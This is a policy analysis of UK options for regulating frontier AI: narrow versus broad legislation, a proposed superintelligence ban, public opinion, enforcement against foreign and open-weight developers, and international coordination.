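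Politicians find it easier to agree on controlling severe risks than on creating a general AI regulator. Conservative peers were divided over a cross-sector law. Lord Holmes wanted one with a statutory AI Authority. Lord Harper would accept a short Act telling existing regulators to follow common principles, but opposed a single regulator. Lord Markham thought no single body could cover everything from health to defence, but said everyone would agree on the need for controls in a few areas, including AI that gives people dangerous knowledge about biological weapons.

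Support for stronger rules on advanced AI crosses party lines. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which called for statutory powers over frontier models in November, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that the Plaid Cymru MP was preparing to lead that debate in the same month. But the human rights committee, also cross-party, wants a broad law. Agreement among interested backbenchers has not so far changed ministers' positions on either frontier powers or a broad law.

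In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute said it would accept a narrow bill only if the government also strengthened the existing regulators and published a timetable for closing the other gaps. Ritchie and colleagues would likewise combine a frontier regulator with separate updates to the law on copyright, discrimination and AI agents.

### The case against

Critics reply that a narrow law would guard against disasters that may never happen but leave people exposed to harms happening now. Holmes and the Joint Committee on Human Rights both hold versions of this view. The committee heard evidence of AI systems that create sexualised images of women and girls, profile prisoners in ways that affect ethnic minorities most, and flag workers for discipline without good reason. A law on national security risks would cover none of these. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*,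 describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm.

The critics are right that the supermarket's applicants would gain nothing from the narrow law, but the comparison is a little unfair to it. AI agents have already broken into government systems, so the threat it addresses is no longer hypothetical. A severe harm can also justify a law even if it is unlikely, as with nuclear safety.

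It is more reasonable to worry that ministers would treat a narrow law as sufficient, and the Tony Blair Institute anticipated this worry. It advised the government to call a narrow measure a "frontier-AI safety bill", because "AI bill" would suggest more than the bill delivered. It also warned against framing the measure solely in terms of national security, which is how ministers now mostly discuss it.

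Britain's law on connected devices is a discouraging precedent. Ministers put three of the thirteen voluntary guidelines into law, and since then they have mostly added exemptions and recognised foreign labels.

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, another Conservative peer, gave a different reason not to rush. She wanted a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation and embryology, followed by consultation papers, so that the public could debate the moral questions before Parliament settled them. Warnock's report appeared in 1984 and the Act that followed it in 1990. Six years might be tolerable for rules on hiring but would be far too long for frontier models, which is a good reason to legislate for the two separately.

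Passing a broad law first might not give applicants their rights sooner either, as the EU's postponement shows. The quickest remedy for them might be a small change to employment or data protection law that required employers to say when AI had helped to reject someone, and on what grounds. That change would not need an AI Authority or a frontier regulator. The narrow bill could include a published timetable for such changes and require ministers to report to Parliament if they missed it.

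### What happened when copyright joined the bill

In 2025 the government decided to replace its short safety bill with a comprehensive one that would also deal with copyright, and it has published neither bill.

By early 2026 ministers had acknowledged that targeted legislation might be needed in at least four areas. Holmes lists these as frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and an "AI growth lab", where companies could try out products under relaxed rules. The King's Speech in May announced a Regulating for Growth Bill with powers for such trials, but no frontier AI bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that successful trials could lead ministers to switch off some laws permanently.

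Copyright holders got little from the delay. In the June debate Lord Black of Brentwood, deputy chairman of the Telegraph's parent company, said ministers had put off even a rule that programs collecting material from websites must identify themselves. Lloyd ended her prepared reply by saying she feared she would not do justice to copyright.

That autumn Narayan, the AI minister, used copyright as an argument against having a bill at all. He told the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build one and because copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in the UK. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

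Breese reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on other people's work without a licence can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime. The copyright owners would have to sue, and a developer that bought licences could train any model it liked. Clement-Jones had told the Lords that 274 licensing agreements between content owners and AI developers already existed.

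Copyright rules also don't address danger, since a model trained entirely on licensed textbooks could still help someone make a pathogen. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Frontier developers also mostly train their models abroad.

### A ban instead of rules

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has proposed a ban, which is quite different from both kinds of regulation. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced on 8 September 2026, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligent AI in Britain. He told the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knew how to keep such a system under human control, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

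The campaign group ControlAI drew up the Bill. An early draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. An individual who developed one could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

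A law that codifies voluntary commitments would require developers to keep them, whereas under the draft a developer could follow its safety framework perfectly and still be guilty of an offence. Following a code of practice or the company's own promises would be no defence to a charge of intentionally developing a superintelligent system. If prosecutors alleged recklessness instead, a court would have to consider the developer's extra precautions, but not those meant to manage the system's risks rather than prevent its development.

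The ban would also apply long before anyone built a superintelligence. Under the draft, helping to develop a superintelligence includes work designed to make a model materially better at breaking into computer systems autonomously. It also includes work towards AI that carries out AI research with little human direction, which leading developers are already pursuing. It might therefore have been illegal in Britain to train the model behind the supermarket's hiring tool, or a security firm's tool for finding weaknesses in its clients' networks.

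The draft ban makes some steps towards superintelligence criminal whatever the justification. Supporters would say that this is the purpose, because a ban that waited for the finished system would come too late. A narrow law lets a developer keep improving its models as long as it can justify each step. If Sobel is right that nobody can control a superintelligence, however, a strict narrow law would also in effect block its release, since no developer could show reasonable grounds for thinking it safe.

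More than 70 MPs and peers from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the SNP and other parties, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the Bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), published the day Sobel introduced the Bill, reported that the government had already said a ban was not the "right approach" but had left open narrower measures on national security risks. The Commons had scheduled the Bill's next debate for 13 November. Backbench bills very rarely become law without the government's help.

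The ban may still have helped the narrow option by making it look moderate, but could equally hurt it if ministers come to see any frontier law as a step towards prohibition.

### What the public wants

Surveys consistently find that most people in Britain want AI regulated, but the answers depend heavily on what the question mentions.

Holmes and Clement-Jones both cite Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator, though neither gives the wording of the question. Clement-Jones says the regulator would have enforcement powers, and adds that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. Support for regulation is thus much lower when the question raises competition from abroad than when it mentions only a regulator.

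An earlier survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in March 2025, came closer to the subject of a narrow law. Of the more than 3,500 people surveyed, 88% thought it important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

A YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, reported by TIME in February 2025, found that 87% of respondents supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. The 27-point gap suggests that many people want tests but not a ban. However, ControlAI chose the questions, and no developer or regulator could prove that a system is safe.

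None of these questions made people choose between a narrow law and a broad one, or mentioned any drawbacks. Ministers would learn more by asking whether people would wait an extra month for a new AI model so that officials could test it, and whether they would rather Parliament dealt first with dangerous models or with unfair decisions about jobs and benefits.

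## Can a UK law bind developers based abroad?

Parliament can impose legal duties on any company that supplies a frontier model to people in Britain, wherever the company is based. Enforcing those duties is harder, and depends mostly on whether the company has staff, money or customers in Britain that it doesn't want to lose. The largest American developers have all three.

Ministers worry that Britain would lose access to the best models if it used this power. Evidence from past releases supports this worry less than they suggest, but the American government could still prove them right.

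### What connects a foreign developer to Britain

| Connection | How a law could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and staff | Inspect premises, question staff, collect fines from local assets | The company can move people and assets abroad |
| Supply to British users | Make safety duties a condition of doing business here | A company with no British income loses little by leaving |
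| British data centres | Demand information from the operator, or stop it running a model | The model can run in another country |
| Public contracts | Put safety terms in the contract | Only companies that want government work are affected |

Supply to British users should be the main test of whether the law applies to a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices, and a law that covered only companies with British staff would give them a reason to close those offices. Other connections to the UK, such as offices and staff, are more useful for enforcing duties than for deciding who has them.

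The Act would also have to state clearly that it applies abroad, because judges presume that British laws do not govern what foreigners do in other countries. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American engineering company, hand over documents it held overseas. KBR had British subsidiaries but no office of its own in the UK, and the law the Office relied on did not clearly extend to such a company. Under a frontier AI law that was similarly unclear, a developer's London subsidiary might have to answer questions while its American parent withheld the test results.

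Parliament has applied UK law to conduct abroad before. The Bribery Act 2010 covers any company that does part of its business in the UK, even if it pays the bribe abroad. A law on frontier AI could likewise cover training and internal use in California by a company that sells its models in the UK.

### How existing laws reach foreign companies

The Online Safety Act covers services run from abroad if they have "links" with the UK. A service has links if it has a significant number of UK users, or if the UK is one of its target markets. It also has links if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to think it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. If a frontier AI law used this last test, it would cover a developer that had never sought UK customers but whose model was usable in the UK and dangerous to people there.

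The NIS regime for cyber security takes a similar approach. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a law firm's briefing on the Bill as introduced, explains that the regime would cover data centres, IT providers and critical suppliers that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. The existing regulations also require digital service providers based abroad to appoint a UK representative whom regulators can contact.

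The Bill adds fines of up to £100,000 a day for continuing breaches and lets ministers give companies national security directions that override their other legal duties, but these directions cannot override American law. If the US government banned a developer from sharing a model that the UK government had ordered it to share, the developer would have to break one country's law or leave one of the two markets.

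Smith describes the AI agent clause in the same Bill as a power over AI companies "located anywhere in the world". Ministers may be able to write regulations that apply to foreign companies, but that doesn't ensure the companies will comply.

The case of Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, shows how long that can take. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the law did not cover Clearview's work for foreign police forces. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that it did, after more than three years of argument about jurisdiction alone.

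### When a company has no British assets

The American message board 4chan has no office in Britain. When Ofcom began enforcing the Online Safety Act against it, 4chan sued the regulator in a US federal court, and its lawyers said it would not pay a fine. American courts don't normally collect fines for foreign governments, so Ofcom can't rely on them to collect the £20,000 it fined 4chan.

A UK law can put pressure on other companies instead of on the foreign developer. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a service. In more serious cases the court can order internet providers and app stores to block it.

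These orders would probably work better against an AI developer than against a message board. Message board users can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. But a bank that spends £5 million a year on a developer's models needs a contract, invoices and a lawful way to pay, and is unlikely to break a court order to keep using the models.

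The UK could also put pressure on a foreign developer through its managers. If the Act made it a crime to give the regulator false information, an executive based abroad who did so might risk arrest when visiting the UK. Extradition would be much less certain, because the conduct would normally have to be a crime in the other country too.

Large companies sometimes give way before any of this happens. In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's model, to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, and within days X restricted what Grok could do with pictures of real people. Narayan later said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world", apparently meaning Elon Musk. Other governments were also threatening X at the time, so British law was not the only pressure on the company.

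### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is the easiest developer for a British regulator to reach. Inspectors could enter its London offices and question researchers, and a court could enforce a fine against Google's British property and income.

Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California. Suppose the London team finds that a new Gemini model has crossed a risk threshold, and executives in California release it anyway. If the law's duties fell only on the British subsidiary, the subsidiary could say that it had reported the result and had no power to stop the release. The duties therefore have to cover the whole corporate group, with fines based on the group's worldwide turnover.

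A UK law could punish Google for doing so much of its research in Britain. The best way to prevent this is to place the same duties on every company that supplies a frontier model in the UK. Google would then gain little by moving its researchers to California, because it would still have to comply to sell Gemini in Britain.

### An American developer with only customers here

Suppose a company in San Francisco has no British office but earns £600 million a year from British customers. It hides a serious incident, and the regulator fines it £100 million. The company refuses to pay.

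English courts can already order someone who owes money to a debtor to pay the creditor instead. If British customers owe the developer £50 million, the regulator could try to collect half of the fine that way. It could then ask for an order against the cloud companies that resell the model, some of which have large British businesses. The developer would probably pay the equivalent of two months' British revenue rather than lose the rest.

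The regulator would find it harder to enforce the Act against a company that earned nothing in Britain. It would also struggle to inspect anything in San Francisco without the company's consent or help from American authorities. Travers Smith notes that the cyber security bill makes it easier for British regulators to share information with authorities overseas, but that doesn't give British inspectors the right to enter premises in California. In practice, the Act would have to require the developer to produce its records and let British testers use the model remotely as a condition of supplying it in the UK.

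### A Chinese model that people have already downloaded

Open-weight models are the hardest case. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Suppose a Chinese developer with no British business publishes one, and 20,000 people in Britain download it before AISI finds that it can break into hospital networks. The developer might not pay a British fine, and an order to the developer would not delete those copies.

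Britain doesn't control the websites that distribute such models either. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories and pass through GitHub and Hugging Face, both based in the US. A court could order these sites to block British downloads. That might slow the spread of a new model, but copies would soon appear elsewhere.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its models.

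British law could apply to businesses that use the model or offer it to others. For example, it could impose duties on a company in Leeds that sold access to the Chinese model, or removed its safeguards and republished it. Ministers could also keep the model out of government contracts and essential services. These measures would reduce the danger from careless organisations but do almost nothing to stop a criminal who has a copy of the model.

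This is a strong argument for international rules on open release, but a weak one against regulating the other two developers, because a safety law can be worth having even if it doesn't reach everyone.

### Would developers withhold their models?

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that he opposed making independent tests of frontier models compulsory before release. He said the difficulty would come if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*). He also said that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Days earlier the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

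Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds based his argument on the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. But his two points, that British law could not reach American developers and that they would withhold models to avoid it, conflict, because developers would have no reason to withhold models unless the law affected them. The better version of his argument is that Britain's main power over these companies is access to its market, and that using this power might hurt Britain more than them.

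The best available evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study that Smith cited. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the US, the EU and the UK, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

Developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, a total of 68 cases, apparently with the two markets counted separately. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of these cases to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

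The main regulatory cause of delay was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Image, audio and video features seemed to face more obstacles than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period and nobody could yet enforce them.

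The study therefore shows that companies hold products back for legal reasons, but not that a narrow frontier law would make them do so, since neither market was enforcing one. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, was unavailable in Britain and the EU that January. Britain had no AI law for OpenAI to avoid, although Fortune (2025) used Sora's absence from both markets to illustrate the downsides of regulation.

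GovAI found more delays in the EU than in Britain, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how those rules applied to language models. If that is right, a British frontier AI regulator could avoid some delays by publishing clear guidance before the duties begin.

The delays were also less serious than the percentages suggest:

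- Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use it immediately.
- Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, the highest rate of the four companies.
- Delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 there were none for publicly released models.

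The study is limited by its reliance on companies' public explanations, since a company might prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. It also gives the delay of a minor feature the same weight as the delay of a major model. And it covers only American companies, which leaves out Mistral AI and every Chinese developer.

### When leaving would make sense

Whether a company complied or left the British market would depend on what compliance cost it. Suppose the San Francisco developer with £600 million of British revenue releases five models a year, a British compliance team costs £3 million a year, and a month's delay to each model loses £2.5 million in British sales. The total cost is £15.5 million a year, or about 2.6% of its British revenue. The company would give up £600 million to avoid that cost only if it were very worried about the precedent or very angry about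 the law.

A developer based abroad might still release each model elsewhere first. Delaying a worldwide launch by a month to suit one country would cost far more than £2.5 million, so a law that required testing before British release could easily make British customers wait. Officials could avoid most of the wait by starting their tests while the developer was still running its own.

Even a short wait weakens security. Smith points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. If British defenders received such tools a month after everyone else, attackers abroad could use them first. The law should therefore let selected British defenders use a model while testing continues.

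Some companies have withdrawn services from a country after regulators acted against them. The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British users in September 2025 after the data protection regulator said it planned to fine Imgur's parent company. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 when the Italian regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but it made changes and came back about four weeks later.

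OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so it has less bargaining power, but in 2025 OpenAI counted it among its top three markets for paying ChatGPT subscribers.

AISI's early access is also a separate issue from ordinary customers' access. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose early access to American tools. That fear is more reasonable than the fear that ChatGPT will become unavailable in Britain, because developers give AISI early access voluntarily and earn nothing from it. A legal right to test models before their British release would replace part of this voluntary access, but it would not cover models that developers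 never planned to release in Britain.

### Pressure from Washington

American companies have commercial reasons to stay in Britain, but the US government may have other priorities. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. It suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

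In September, the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the justification "because they're American companies". A British law would not have prevented the request. It might have given Anthropic a legal reason to refuse, or it might have led the White House to turn the request into an order.

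Washington could also use trade to apply pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. A UK frontier AI law would apply to companies of any nationality, but most of those it covered would be American, so the White House could easily call it discriminatory.

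Britain and the US signed the Tech Prosperity Deal a month later, during Trump's state visit. In the memorandum, which covers AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, they promised closer work between AISI and its American counterpart. The deal isn't legally binding, and the two governments tied it to progress on their wider trade agreement. The US suspended it in December 2025, reportedly because Britain had not conceded enough on issues like food standards.

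So Britain's cooperation with the US on AI can suffer even when Britain has passed no AI law. A minister could conclude that Britain should avoid giving Washington another grievance, or that not legislating gives Britain little protection. The second conclusion fits the events of 2025 and 2026 slightly better, although nobody knows what else Washington might have done if Britain had legislated.

The American position is not fixed either. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The White House would find it awkward to treat a British reporting duty as an attack on American companies while imposing its own. A British power to delay a release is much more likely to cause a dispute, which is a reason to introduce reporting first.

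### What the companies want

The developers would probably react to a UK law much as they have to other laws. None opposes all regulation, and each has tried to limit how many different rules it must follow.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it, but said it would prefer a national standard. OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or agreed to testing by the US government. Google signed the EU's code but complained that the code and the EU's AI Act could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for "smart regulation" aimed at the real risks.

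In 2023 the British trade body techUK welcomed the Conservative government's approach, which relied on principles and existing regulators. It also asked ministers to improve the regulators' expertise and coordination. techUK took this position before the Seoul commitments and before Labour promised binding rules, so it is weak evidence of whether techUK would oppose a narrow law now.

A British law that accepted safety documents written for California or the EU would meet the companies' most consistent demand, but it would not settle the argument about compulsory testing, which goes beyond what any of those laws requires. A company may support regulation in principle and then oppose every clause that would delay a product, so ministers would learn more by publishing a draft bill and asking each developer which clauses would make it withhold a model.

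### Should an international agreement come first?

The government's proposal for reaching developers based abroad is the Manchester Compact, which Burnham wants to negotiate through the G20 in 2027. Narayan said in October that AISI would help shape a shared understanding of technical standards.

The G20 is a sensible place to start, because the United States and China are both members and most frontier developers are in one or the other. Unlike any British Act, an agreement between them could commit China to controlling the release of dangerous open-weight models, and it would stop developers from gaining an advantage by moving to a country with weaker rules. Waiting for it would also save Parliament from passing an Act that it soon had to rewrite.

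However, the G20 works by consensus and has no court or inspectors. The US or China could block the Compact, or agree to it only after removing anything that would constrain their own companies. A text that all members accept by the end of 2027 may therefore be close to the Seoul commitments, which most leading developers have already signed.

Under British constitutional law, even a binding treaty would put no duties on a company in Britain until Parliament passed an Act, because a treaty by itself binds only the government. Burnham's plan would therefore still need domestic legislation at the end, whereas his critics would start with it. If ministers waited for the Compact before drafting that legislation, the first duties could be years away.

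The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would pursue domestic laws and an international convention at the same time, describing them as "interlocking". It published its report in November alongside a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention in 2027. Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

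Supporters of legislating first also say that it would strengthen Britain's position in international negotiations. A working law would give other governments a text to copy and evidence of what it costs. Companies that already have to comply in one country also have a reason to lobby for the same rules everywhere. This happened with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The US banned most aerosols containing them in 1978, and by the time of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, American manufacturers preferred a worldwide limit to another US-only limit.

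Britain has less leverage than the US had then, so a closer comparison is its digital services tax, a 2% charge on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Britain introduced the tax in 2020 and promised to drop it once countries agreed on a common way to tax these companies. The US threatened tariffs in response. In 2021 more than 130 countries, including the US, reached an outline agreement, and the US withdrew that threat. But the part of the agreement that would have replaced the tax never took effect, so Britain kept collecting it despite continued US complaints.

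The tax supports both sides of the argument. Acting first did not prevent a deal, and Britain still had the tax when the deal stalled. But Washington has resented the tax for years. A safety law would raise no money and would be easier to defend as a security measure, but it could cost American companies more if it delayed their products.

Parliament could reduce the conflict by giving the duties different starting dates. The duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents could begin within months, since the main developers already do much of this elsewhere. The duty to submit models for testing could begin once enough other countries had agreed to something similar, or on 1 January 2029 if they had not. British negotiators would then go to the G20 with a law already passed and a public deadline.
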